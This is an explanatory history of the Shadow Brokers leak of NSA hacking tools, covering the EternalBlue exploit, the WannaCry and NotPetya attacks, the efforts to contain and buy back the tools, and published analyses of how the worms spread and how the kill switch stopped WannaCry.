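# The Shadow Brokers leak of NSA exploits and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks

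## The leak and the two attacks

In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying. One of them, EternalBlue, released on 14 April 2017, gave its user control of Windows computers over a network. Four weeks later, malicious software called WannaCry used EternalBlue in an attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom for the files on them. At the end of June, NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, destroyed data at Ukrainian banks and ministries and at foreign companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, but North Korea and Russia deny responsibility.

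Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the tool became public. Two months after the fix came out, the attack still worked on a very large number of machines.

### One flaw and the words for it

Windows computers share files through Server Message Block (SMB), a protocol, or agreed format for the messages that two machines exchange. When someone opens a document stored on a colleague's computer, SMB carries the request and the reply. Microsoft's software for handling version 1 of SMB had a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do what the software should forbid. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), an attacker could send specially crafted messages to a machine running this software and make it execute code of the attacker's choosing.

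An exploit is a program that makes use of a vulnerability. EternalBlue is an exploit that the NSA wrote for a vulnerability Microsoft had created by accident. The Center for Internet Security's *EternalBlue* (2019), a short primer on the tool, warns that it can put a whole network and every device connected to it at risk. Microsoft could remove the vulnerability, but nobody could remove the exploit once copies were on thousands of hard drives.

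A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The SMB flaw was a zero-day during the years when the NSA knew of it and Microsoft did not. It stopped being one on 14 March 2017, when Microsoft published security bulletin MS17-010 and released patches that removed the flaw from machines where they were installed. Later accounts often miss this change. *Ghost hackers*, a 2026 retrospective, describes EternalBlue as a family of zero-day vulnerabilities, which fits the years of secret use but not the day the Shadow Brokers published it, when the patch was a month old. The label is nearly accurate for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Most owners of those systems could get no patch until 13 May 2017, the day after WannaCry struck.

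WannaCry was a worm, malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without a user's help. According to the security company mnemonic (2017), the worm looked for machines that answered SMB messages, both on the local network and across the internet, and broke in with EternalBlue. It then installed DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor from the same leak, which lets an intruder load further code. The worm used this backdoor to load ransomware, which encrypted the victim's files and asked for $300 in bitcoin to unlock them.

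NotPetya also displayed a demand for $300, but researchers found that victims could not recover their data by paying. Software built to destroy data, even if it looks like ransomware, is called a wiper. NotPetya used both EternalBlue and passwords taken from the memory of infected machines for lateral movement, which is the spread from one machine to others inside the same organisation's network.

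### Whose tools they were, and who took them

The Shadow Brokers claimed to have stolen from the Equation Group, a name that Kaspersky, a security company in Moscow, had introduced eighteen months earlier. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) described a team of hackers, active for almost two decades, that had infected thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of victims in more than 30 countries. Some of its tools rewrote the built-in software of hard drives, so an infection survived even when the owner wiped the disk and reinstalled Windows. Kaspersky's announcement did not name a government, but many observers suspected the NSA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*.

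Two findings from August 2016 tied the leaked files to the NSA. Kaspersky published the first in the Securelist article *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*. RC5 and RC6 are encryption methods whose setup repeatedly adds a fixed number. The Equation Group's known malware instead subtracted the negative of that number, which gives the same result. Kaspersky's researchers found 347 instances of encryption code in the leaked archive that did the same, and thought it highly unlikely that anyone had faked them all. A reader, Evgeny Yakovlev, replied under the article that GCC, a widely used compiler, makes this swap automatically when it turns source code into a program. If he is right, the subtraction is much less distinctive than Kaspersky thought. The second finding, which is harder to dispute, came from unpublished documents from Edward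 Snowden, the former NSA contractor. They proved that the files were real and that the Equation Group was the NSA, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (2016).

Four days after WannaCry began, the NSA had still not commented on the Shadow Brokers or any of the leaks, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2017).

The identity of the Shadow Brokers remains unknown. Ten years on, police have arrested nobody for the leak, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026). One suspect was Harold T. Martin III, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge amount of classified material. He went to prison for keeping it, but prosecutors never charged him over the leak, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody. Former NSA staff told reporters that an insider or former insider could have been involved. The most widely believed theory is that a Russian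 intelligence service invented the group for propaganda.

The argument that Russia was behind the leak relies largely on elimination. Schneier argued in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) that the culprit had to be a state able to hack the NSA and willing to publish everything it found. Israel and France had the ability but would not have risked American anger. North Korea and Iran probably lacked the ability. That left Russia and China, and China was trying to get along with Washington at the time.

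This is plausible, but it assumes that the thief had to hack the NSA. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in an online handbook on cyber law, describes two simpler routes. Somebody may have broken into a staging server, a machine that the NSA used to launch attacks. Or an NSA employee may have used the tools on a remote computer and left them there. Either would make the list of suspects much longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, judged that finding the origin of the files was as hard as identifying the culprit.

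The date of the theft is a little clearer. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, put it in 2012 or 2013, based on the documents' timestamps and the tools' limited support for Windows 8, which was then new. The newest file in the first batch of the leak was dated October 2013. Timestamps, if nobody has tampered with them, show the earliest possible date of a theft but are weak evidence of the latest, since a thief in 2015 could have copied files that nobody had touched for two years. Still, somebody outside the NSA most likely held these tools for about three years before the public heard of them.

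### From the first release to NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers released their first files on 13 August 2016, in two encrypted archives. They gave away the key to one, which held nearly 300 megabytes of tools for breaking into firewalls, the devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network. They auctioned the key to the other, asking for one million bitcoin, about a fifteenth of all the bitcoin then in existence. No buyer came forward. On 31 October, the group published a list of servers that the NSA had supposedly hacked.

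In January 2017, the group published a price list of Windows tools at 10 to 250 bitcoin each, or about $680,000 for the full set, as reported in Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database of Windows Exploits for Sale* (2017). The blog emptywheel (2017) counted at least 96 days from this list to the April release, which dates the list to 8 January. Buyers could see little more than names and prices. Still, Jacob Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition InfoSec, inferred from the screenshot that one item might be an SMB zero-day, because its price was far too high for a flaw that Microsoft already knew about.

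US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reacted within days. Its notice of 16 January, *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017, archived by the US cybersecurity agency CISA), recommended that administrators consider switching off SMB version 1 and blocking all SMB traffic at their network boundary. SecurityWeek's *US-CERT Issues Warning After Hackers Offer SMB Zero-Day* connected the advice to the Shadow Brokers' offer. Defenders therefore had a usable countermeasure 57 days before there was a patch and 116 days before WannaCry, though US-CERT warned that switching off or blocking SMB could cut people off from shared files and devices.

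In February Microsoft skipped its monthly security updates. On 14 March it released MS17-010, after a warning from the NSA. Because the bulletin credited nobody with finding the flaws, Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) speculated about who had reported them to Microsoft. On 16 March, in CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), US-CERT urged users to install the update.

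Then, on 14 April, the Shadow Brokers gave the Windows tools away, a date that CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) confirms. Microsoft responded at once with *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which went through twelve exploits by code name. Updates had already dealt with nine of them, and the other three did not work on any supported version of Windows or of Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Some of the holes used by the nine had been closed years earlier, one as far back as 2008, but those used by four of the exploits, including EternalBlue, had stayed open until MS17-010.

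| Date | Event | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | First release: firewall tools | 213 before |
| 8 January 2017 | Price list of Windows tools | 65 before |
| 16 January 2017 | US-CERT advice on SMB | 57 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues MS17-010 | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 after |
| 13 May 2017 | Free patches for Windows XP and other unsupported versions | 60 after |
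| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 after |

An organisation on a supported version of Windows had 31 days to install the patch before EternalBlue became public and another 28 before WannaCry, or 59 in all. By the time of NotPetya it had had 105 days, including 46 after WannaCry had shown the risk of not patching. These intervals set an upper limit on what patching could do, but they don't show how many organisations used the time. Because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, even promptly patching most machines was not a complete defence against it.

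### What could have limited the damage

The two attacks did a great deal of harm, but both ended. New WannaCry infections had nearly stopped within four days. Three deliberate measures might explain why the damage was not greater.

Containment means keeping a dangerous tool from others, or getting it back once it is lost. It appears to have failed completely here, though it may have bought time, since some years seem to have passed between the theft and the publication. Patching removes the flaw that the tool needs, but the software's maker must first learn of the flaw. Microsoft learned of this one because the NSA had lost control of the exploit, so the failure of containment led fairly directly to the patch. The remaining measure, all other defensive adaptation, reduces what a tool can do once others have it. This includes switching off SMB version 1, dividing a network into separate parts,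 and keeping backups and recovery plans.

Luck is the fourth candidate. WannaCry contained a kill switch, a check that made it stop if a certain web domain answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the unowned domain on the afternoon of 12 May, a little over seven hours after the outbreak began, and the worm stopped spreading from machines that could reach it. How much of this was skill is debatable, but no defender had planned for the kill switch, and the attackers could easily have left it out. The Shadow Brokers' timing may have mattered as much. If they had published EternalBlue in January instead of advertising it, everyone would have had the exploit before a patch existed.

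Which of the four limited the damage also matters for a newer kind of theft, that of AI model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, much as anyone with a copy of EternalBlue could use the exploit. If patching limited the damage in 2017, the case is reassuring only to the extent that something like a patch exists for whatever a stolen model can do.

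Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the question. Official statements and court files cover containment, meaning what the NSA and the prosecutors did after the loss. Malware analysts can tell which defences would have stopped the malware on a given machine, but not how many machines had them. Estimating that number requires counts from scans of the internet and from the sinkhole, the server on which defenders logged infected machines' connections to the kill-switch domain. Mathematical models of worms can estimate what would have happened without the patch or the kill switch, but they rely on some strong assumptions. Auditors and economists have studied what victims lost and why some recovered faster than others. Comparisons with other leaks and other worms are probably the best way to check the role of luck, which is very hard to distinguish from good defence in a single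 case.

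## The public record of attempts to contain the tools

As far as the public knows, nobody recovered the stolen tools or stopped copies from spreading. Quite a few people tried, including FBI agents and two security researchers with a crowdfunding page. Court papers and press investigations describe most of these efforts in some detail, but many of the important facts come from anonymous officials.

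### Secrecy inside the NSA

The tools came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit. Much of its material was so sensitive that staff at first kept it only in safes. The agency allowed locked file cabinets instead when the weight of the safes began to threaten the building, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a November 2017 New York Times investigation. Software is harder to secure because a large amount of it fits on a device small enough for a key ring.

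After Edward Snowden left with hundreds of thousands of documents in 2013, the NSA planned tighter controls under the name Secure the Net, including a rule requiring two people for any transfer of data to removable media. According to emptywheel's account of a report on the programme, the NSA had not made even some of the simplest changes by July 2014. Four measures were still unfinished on 22 August 2016, nine days after the Shadow Brokers' first release. If the theft took place in 2012 or 2013, as the files' dates suggest, the delay did not affect it.

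A senior supervisor had to approve the use of EternalBlue against each target. Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff called it EternalBlueScreen. These details come from a Washington Post investigation that Dan Goodin of Ars Technica summarised in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. The NSA used the exploit for more than five years, and some officials asked during that time whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. One former employee feared that a target might notice the exploit and turn it against the US, in which case "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

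### Copies in other hands before the leak

The NSA may have known that some of its tools were exposed about three years before the public did. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) relied on four people with direct knowledge of the FBI-led investigation. The leading theory at the time was that an NSA operative had carelessly left tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. The operative admitted the mistake soon afterwards, but the NSA did not warn the companies whose products the tools could break into. Instead, it tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools. They detected no foreign spies or criminals using them on American or allied targets, so the agency did not feel obliged to warn the companies immediately.

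This plan depended on the sensors catching most of what happened, and there is good reason to doubt that they could. *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, describes an espionage group of the same name that used NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec does not name countries, but CBS News describes the group as linked to China. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of DoublePulsar, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. These attacks came 135 days before the Shadow Brokers' first release and 348 days before Microsoft's patch.

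Buckeye installed the backdoor with an exploit tool it had written itself, which Symantec calls Bemstour. The tool combined two Windows flaws that were both zero-days in 2016. Two of the leaked NSA exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, also used the first flaw, which Microsoft fixed in MS17-010. The second revealed how the target's memory was laid out, which an attacker needs to know to take control. Microsoft learned of it only when Symantec reported it in September 2018.

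If the NSA's sensors were set to detect DoublePulsar, they missed an attack in Belgium, an American ally, which was just the kind of attack the agency wanted to catch. They may not have been, because the Reuters account mainly concerns the firewall tools in the first release, and the NSA may not yet have known that anyone else had its Windows tools. Either way, the lack of an alarm was poor evidence that the tools were safe.

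Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the NSA tools from captured network traffic, possibly after observing an NSA attack. The group's version of DoublePulsar supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one did, which suggests a separate origin. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing these tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec considers it less likely that Buckeye broke into a badly secured NSA server or had help from an insider.

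If the traffic theory is right, even perfect security at NSA headquarters would not have contained the tools. An attack sends at least part of the exploit and the backdoor across somebody else's network, where a skilled observer can capture what arrives. The NSA's rule requiring approval for each target reduced this risk but could not remove it.

Still, Buckeye's use of the tools was a different kind of containment failure from the later leak. Bemstour did not use EternalBlue, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside the NSA used EternalBlue before April 2017. Buckeye also seems to have attacked only a few organisations, most likely to steal information. A spy agency has its own reasons to keep an exploit secret. The tools were already out of the NSA's control by March 2016, but only publication made them available to everyone.

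### The search for the source and the case of Harold Martin

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, about 20 officers arrived at Harold Martin's house in Maryland with a battering ram and a stun grenade. The officers found 50 terabytes of information, covering 1996 to 2016, in his home, his car and an unlocked shed (Abdollah and Tucker, 2019, *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*).

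Investigators had good grounds for suspecting Martin. A few hours before the first release, a Twitter account allegedly belonging to him asked someone for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks". The judge, whose opinion appears in emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018), treated the timing as a substantial basis for a search warrant. Politico reported that the message went to Kaspersky, which then alerted the US government. Prosecutors also showed that Martin had access to the tools on offer, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Was a Suspect In Shadow Brokers Leak*. But a warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

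The best evidence in Martin's favour is that the Shadow Brokers posted messages while he was detained. Motherboard's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits* points out that these messages were cryptographically signed, so the writer must have held the group's secret key. Martin therefore can't have been the whole group, but he could still have been its source, knowingly or not. His collection included much of what the Shadow Brokers had, according to the Star-Advertiser, and investigators looked into whether thieves or hackers had targeted him. Officials did not believe that he had supplied the files deliberately.

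Martin pleaded guilty to one count of wilful retention of national defence information. On 19 July 2019, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reports that officials never found proof that he had shared the material with anyone.

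The hearing clarified little. Martin's lawyer said that nothing indicated he had meant the Twitter message as an offer to sell, and the prosecutor would say only that the timeline was among the facts of the case. emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) notes that the government complained about the resources it had used investigating Martin, and infers that the government did not think he was behind the leak. The complaint is weak evidence for that, since prosecutors could have made it about someone who was responsible for the leak.

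Another possible source was Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee who also took classified material home. He received 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported that Russian hackers had stolen the files from Pho's home computer by exploiting his Kaspersky antivirus software (cited in Krebs on Security, 2017). Neither the complaint against him nor the announcement of his plea explained what happened to the files.

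The Shadow Brokers' files may have come from more than one theft. The group had three of TAO's "ops disks", which are complete tool kits, and an insider could have carried these out on a thumb drive. It also had files that seem to have been collected at other times, including slide presentations that had no use in hacking. An operative who left tools on a remote computer would probably not have left those there. A source told emptywheel that the range of files would have required at least one origin besides the one under discussion.

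The search for the culprit also did some damage. The NSA gave employees polygraph tests, suspended some of them and asked certain TAO staff to hand in their passports. Fifteen months into the investigation, investigators still didn't know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider or both. Finding the culprit might have prevented another theft, but it probably would not have recovered these files. Jacob Williams of Rendition InfoSec, who had once worked in TAO, warned that the group might have set up a "dead man's switch" to publish all its remaining files if the police caught them.

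### Removing the files, or paying for them

In August 2016 GitHub, Pastebin and Tumblr removed the Shadow Brokers' auction announcement. It had been up for two days before a well-known security researcher drew attention to it, according to Engadget's *Untangling the NSA's latest alleged embarrassment* (2016). GitHub told Motherboard that it had acted because its rules forbid the sale of stolen property. The US government had not pressed for the removal, and GitHub still hosted hacked files from an Italian surveillance company that nobody was selling. Copies of the NSA tools remained available through other file-sharing services, so the removals could inconvenience casual readers but not stop anyone determined to get the files. Defense One's *Did the NSA Get Hacked?* (2016) reports that WikiLeaks also announced that it already had the archive and would release its own copy.

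The auction gave no better opportunity to buy the group's silence, because the Shadow Brokers had promised to release more files to everyone for free if bids reached one million bitcoin, then worth about $568 million. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* quotes the post in which they later called the auction off with the words "No winners". They then offered to publish the password for everyone once they had received 10,000 bitcoin. By January 2017 they had collected about ten bitcoin, or $7,800. Fortune also describes the auction as unsuccessful. On 8 April 2017, the group published the password anyway.

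After WannaCry, the Shadow Brokers advertised a monthly subscription to further files for about $22,000 in Zcash, a digital currency. Two security researchers began raising money to subscribe, hoping to get the flaws fixed before criminals could use them. One of them, Matthew Hickey of the firm Hacker House, said colleagues in the field were evenly split over the idea. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, called it insane to fund criminals. The BBC's *'Cash for hacks' crowd-funding campaign abandoned* reports that Hickey closed the campaign on 1 June 2017, two days after it opened, because his lawyer had warned him of the legal risk. The plan would have given defenders an early look at the files, but the sellers could still have sold copies to anyone else.

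American intelligence agencies reportedly tried something similar in secret. The Intercept's *U.S. Secretly Negotiated With Russians to Buy Stolen NSA Documents* (2018) says the effort began in late December 2016, when officials asked an American in Europe to act as an intermediary. He found a hacker who said he had access to some of the stolen data and correctly predicted several of the Shadow Brokers' releases. The hacker wanted immunity from prosecution but would not fully identify himself, and the talks collapsed.

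A Russian with suspected ties to intelligence officers and criminals then offered to handle a sale. According to Rosenberg (2018), in *American Spies Gave $100,000 to Russian Who Wanted to Sell Material*, his asking price fell from about $10 million to just over $1 million. In spring 2017 he handed over a sample at a Berlin bar. The files were genuine, but the Shadow Brokers had already published them, so the CIA refused to pay. The talks resumed, and in September the intermediary delivered $100,000 in cash to a Berlin hotel room as a first instalment. Almost everything the Russian supplied in return concerned Donald Trump and the 2016 election, which the Americans had said they did not want. They broke off the deal in early 2018.

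The CIA called the story that it had lost $100,000 "patently false" (CBS News, *CIA calls report of $100K payment to Russian "fictional"*, 2018). Rosenberg replied that he had never named the CIA as the source of the money. The two reporters' accounts otherwise agree on most points, but they aren't fully independent, because both reporters interviewed a Russian intermediary in Germany. The Intercept also had documents about the negotiations, which list tweets that the NSA sent as signals to the Russians, beginning with one about Samuel Morse's telegraph patent on 20 June 2017. Anyone can confirm that the tweets exist, but that alone doesn't prove they were signals, since a forger could have picked them out afterwards.

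Nobody involved seems to have expected the purchase to make other copies disappear. In WFAE's *How U.S. Spies Tried And Failed To Retrieve Stolen Cyberweapons* (2018), Rosenberg explained that in early 2017 the NSA was still struggling to work out what it had lost. Seeing the full set would have let it take protective measures. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017), but a thief who sells back stolen software, unlike one who sells back a missile, can keep a copy. The buyer mostly learns what was taken, which could still have been worth a lot more than $1 million to defenders.

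### The warning to Microsoft

The NSA already had part of that inventory by January 2017. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* compared the price list published that month with the Windows files released in April and found that they matched down to the version numbers, so the agency knew in January which Windows tools it had to worry about.

It may have decided in principle to warn software makers even earlier. A former senior official in the Obama administration told the Washington Post that the first release, in August 2016, set off a robust discussion. The exploits had by then lost some of their intelligence value, and the administration decided that the NSA would alert the affected companies. The newspaper's sources confirmed that the agency eventually told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw, but they did not give a date. The NSA could have told Microsoft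 soon after the August release or as late as the weeks before the patch. The timing matters a great deal in judging how well the NSA handled the loss, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

Microsoft blamed an unspecified last-minute problem for the skipped February updates. Goodin notes that it had never cancelled a monthly release before. The SMB fix came out four weeks later, so Microsoft may still have been working on it in February, though the company has not confirmed this. On the day of the April leak, it said that no individual or organisation other than reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". Engadget suspected that this was not the whole truth. If the NSA had reported the SMB flaw before anyone released the exploit, that might not strictly count as contact about those materials.

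Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, credited the NSA for telling Microsoft about the flaw but complained that no senior official had told the world how serious it was. US-CERT had issued notices in January and March, but administrators did not hear that the NSA had an exploit for this particular flaw and that strangers were offering it for sale. Knowing this would have given them a strong reason to install MS17-010 before March's other updates.

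The case for keeping quiet was that a public alarm would have confirmed that the tools were real and shown attackers where to look while many machines had no patch. Confirmation was a minor concern by March, since researchers had long accepted that the earlier files came from the NSA. The risk of guiding attackers was more serious, although they could already find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of Microsoft's software. On balance, McNerney's complaint seems fair for the 31 days between the patch and the leak, but a loud warning in the weeks before the patch could well have done more harm than good.

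### Who reused the tools after April 2017

Outsiders quickly put the leaked tools to use. Within about two weeks of the April release, before WannaCry, internet scans had counted more than 200,000 machines infected with them, mainly with DoublePulsar.

In May 2017 the Croatian researcher Miroslav Štampar found EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, including four SMB exploits. It waited a day before downloading most of the tools, which made it harder to notice, and it carried no destructive payload. That September the security company Proofpoint saw criminals add EternalBlue to Retefe, a trojan that steals from online bank accounts, mainly in Austria, Sweden, Switzerland and Japan. The exploit let Retefe spread from the first infected computer to others on the same network.

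Early in 2018 Sean Dillon, a researcher at the security firm RiskSense, rewrote three of the other exploits, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy and EternalChampion, to work on unpatched versions of Windows going back to Windows 2000. He added them to Metasploit, a free toolkit that professionals use to test networks and that criminals can also download. People who had no part in the theft had thus made the published tools more reliable and easier to use, and no later arrest or takedown could have reversed that.

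### Attributions, charges and deterrence

Governments could still try to punish those who used the tools. In December 2017 the White House publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry, and in February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The US Justice Department announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, in September 2018 and against two more North Koreans in February 2021. In October 2020 it charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. The department announced no arrests in either case, and all nine defendants worked for governments that were very unlikely to hand them over.

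There is little sign that any of this deterred reuse of the tools. NotPetya can't test that, because it struck almost six months before the White House named North Korea. According to prosecutors, in April 2018, two months after the public accusation over NotPetya, the GRU officers targeted investigators of a nerve agent poisoning, and the North Koreans were still stealing from financial companies in 2020. This shows that the accusations did not stop the hacking, but not that either group was still using the leaked NSA tools.

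Buckeye is a closer test of whether criminal charges take a tool out of use. The United States indicted three alleged members of the group in November 2017, but Symantec saw attackers use Bemstour and Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. Somebody was still developing Bemstour in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second of the two flaws it exploited. Buckeye's other known tools had disappeared in mid-2017, before the indictment. The group's members may have become more careful after it was exposed, or they may have passed Bemstour to somebody else. Neither explanation suggests that the charges ended the tool's use.

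Neither North Korea nor Russia is known to have released another EternalBlue worm on the scale of the 2017 attacks. Fear of punishment might be part of the reason, but many owners had also patched their machines by the time the first charges came, so a repeat would have achieved less. Because either explanation could account for the absence of another attack, that absence is weak evidence of deterrence.

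### What secrecy could be hiding

Most of the documents that could settle these questions are classified. The officials who spoke to reporters were anonymous, and some had an interest in how the story was told. The NSA, for instance, would look better if the leak was one former operative's mistake and not a sign of a wider failure. Reuters' sources favoured that theory in September 2016, but a year later the range of leaked files had made it look inadequate.

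A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can see failures of containment much more easily than successes. If the NSA quietly persuaded a company to fix a flaw before the Shadow Brokers published the matching exploit, the public would have seen only an ordinary software update, and if it bought back or destroyed the only stolen copy of an exploit, the public would have seen nothing. In May 2017 the Shadow Brokers claimed to hold 75 percent of the NSA's arsenal and threatened to release newer exploits for Windows 10. No such release is publicly known. Secret countermeasures could explain this, but the group may also have been bluffing, since every file it published was older than Windows 10.

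## What the code shows about which defences could work

The NSA's records of the leak are classified, but anyone can examine the code of WannaCry and NotPetya. Security researchers began reverse engineering the programs within hours of each attack, reading their instructions and running copies on spare computers. Others can repeat these tests, so the results are much more reliable than anonymous officials' accounts of the hunt for the thief. The results also show why the patch could stop WannaCry from spreading to a machine but could not stop NotPetya from doing so.

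### How EternalBlue got in without a password

A program that receives data sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, to hold it. If the program writes more data than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites the memory next to the buffer. EternalBlue caused this error, called a buffer overflow, in the part of Windows that handled SMB version 1.

Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017) traces the overflow to an arithmetic error in code that converted a list of file properties from one format to another. If the list ran past the end of the message, Windows shortened it but updated only the lower half of the number that recorded its length. A clerk would make the same mistake by shortening a list from 10,000 entries to 9,990 and correcting only the last four digits of the count, which would then read 19,990. Windows set aside enough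 memory for the shortened list, then copied in more data than would fit.

The attacker chose the contents of the excess data, which overwrote Windows' records of where to store the next incoming message and what to run afterwards. The attacker could therefore make Windows store a program and run it. This happened in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code can do almost anything on the machine.

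*Working mechanism of Eternalblue and its application in ransomworm* (Liu, 2021) describes how the attack began with an anonymous login, so it needed no password. It also needed no click, because the file-sharing service answers messages even when nobody is at the keyboard. Strong passwords and staff training about suspicious emails therefore did not help once the worm could send messages to a vulnerable machine.

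Switching off SMB version 1 helped, since the flaw was in that version. The protocol dates from the early 1990s, and Windows has used a newer version by default since 2006, according to Kaspersky. Microsoft had kept version 1 to support old software, but many offices could probably have done without it.

Attackers still needed a way to deliver a larger program, and the leaked kit included an SMB backdoor, DoublePulsar, that let them do this. DoublePulsar ran only in memory and waited for a type of message that ordinary file sharing almost never uses. A restart removed it, but anyone could reinstall it if the machine was still unpatched. WannaCry contained code that seems to have come from DoublePulsar, modified to load the ransomware. The worm also looked for machines where someone else had already installed DoublePulsar, and there were many of these after the April leak.

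Newer versions of Windows had some protection even without the patch. EternalBlue placed its code in a region of memory from which Windows 7 allowed code to run. Later versions blocked this, and the latest 64-bit versions of Windows 10 also moved the region to an unpredictable address. These changes make whole classes of exploit harder to write, so they can work against flaws the defender doesn't know about. Microsoft conceded that an attacker could get round them on early versions of Windows 10 that lacked certain optional protections. It also had a commercial interest in praising Windows 10.

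### WannaCry step by step

Microsoft (2017) published an analysis while the outbreak was still under way. With later work by other researchers, it gives this sequence:

1. When WannaCry started, it tried to reach a long, meaningless web address. If a server answered, the program stopped.
2. If nothing answered, WannaCry installed itself as a Windows service, a background program that starts again after every reboot. It then searched for other machines. One part of the program worked through addresses on the local network, while another tried random addresses across the internet.
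3. When it found a machine that answered SMB messages, it tried EternalBlue. If the exploit succeeded, the DoublePulsar code loaded a new copy of WannaCry, which began again at the first step.
4. Meanwhile, the ransomware encrypted documents, pictures, databases and many other kinds of file. It deleted the copies that Windows keeps for restoring earlier versions, then showed its ransom demand, which it carried in 28 languages.

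The exploit did not work every time, because an overflow succeeds only if the right data is next to the buffer. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed Marcus Hutchins, reports that the worm stopped trying to infect an address after five attempts. Each copy also stopped scanning after 24 hours and did not resume until the computer rebooted.

Microsoft could not find out how WannaCry entered its first victim, but considered two routes likely: an email that tricked someone into running the file, or a direct attack on a machine that answered SMB messages from the internet. A firewall at the edge of the network that blocked such messages would have closed the second route. Once one machine in an office had the worm, the firewall would not have protected the others, because messages between them usually don't pass through it.

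WannaCry's developers seem to have done little work on the exploit. Liu compared their version of EternalBlue with the one in Metasploit, a free testing toolkit, and found the code almost the same. This gave defenders another way to block it, since antivirus software can recognise code it has seen before. Kryptos Logic noted that most antivirus products could block WannaCry within two weeks of the outbreak, and inferred that machines still being infected had outdated protection or none.

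### Why registering a web address stopped the worm

Hutchins, who writes under the name MalwareTech, did not know what the address was for when he registered it. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because criminals often use them to send orders to infected machines and whoever owns the domain can count the victims. He recalls in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that a colleague examined the code that evening and told him the registration had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just written the opposite on Twitter. To find out who was right, Hutchins ran WannaCry on a test machine that could reach the domain, and nothing happened. He then blocked the domain on that machine and ran WannaCry again, and it encrypted the files.

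Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers made it check a web address to avoid analysis by researchers like him. Researchers study malware in sandboxes, which are isolated test systems, and some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist. Malware can therefore treat a reply from a nonexistent address as a sign that it is in a sandbox, and stop. Necurs, another piece of malware, does this with five random addresses. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that got a reply behaved as if it were in a sandbox. Another suggestion is that the developers wanted an emergency brake, but Hutchins's explanation seems better, since it would be odd to deliberately build a brake that any stranger could pull for the price of a domain.

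WannaCry checked the kill switch's address only when it started. Once the address answered, each new copy stopped before it could encrypt or spread anything, but copies already running could go on attacking other machines for up to a day. Kryptos Logic credits the switch with averting millions of infections. It did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted or fix the SMB flaw.

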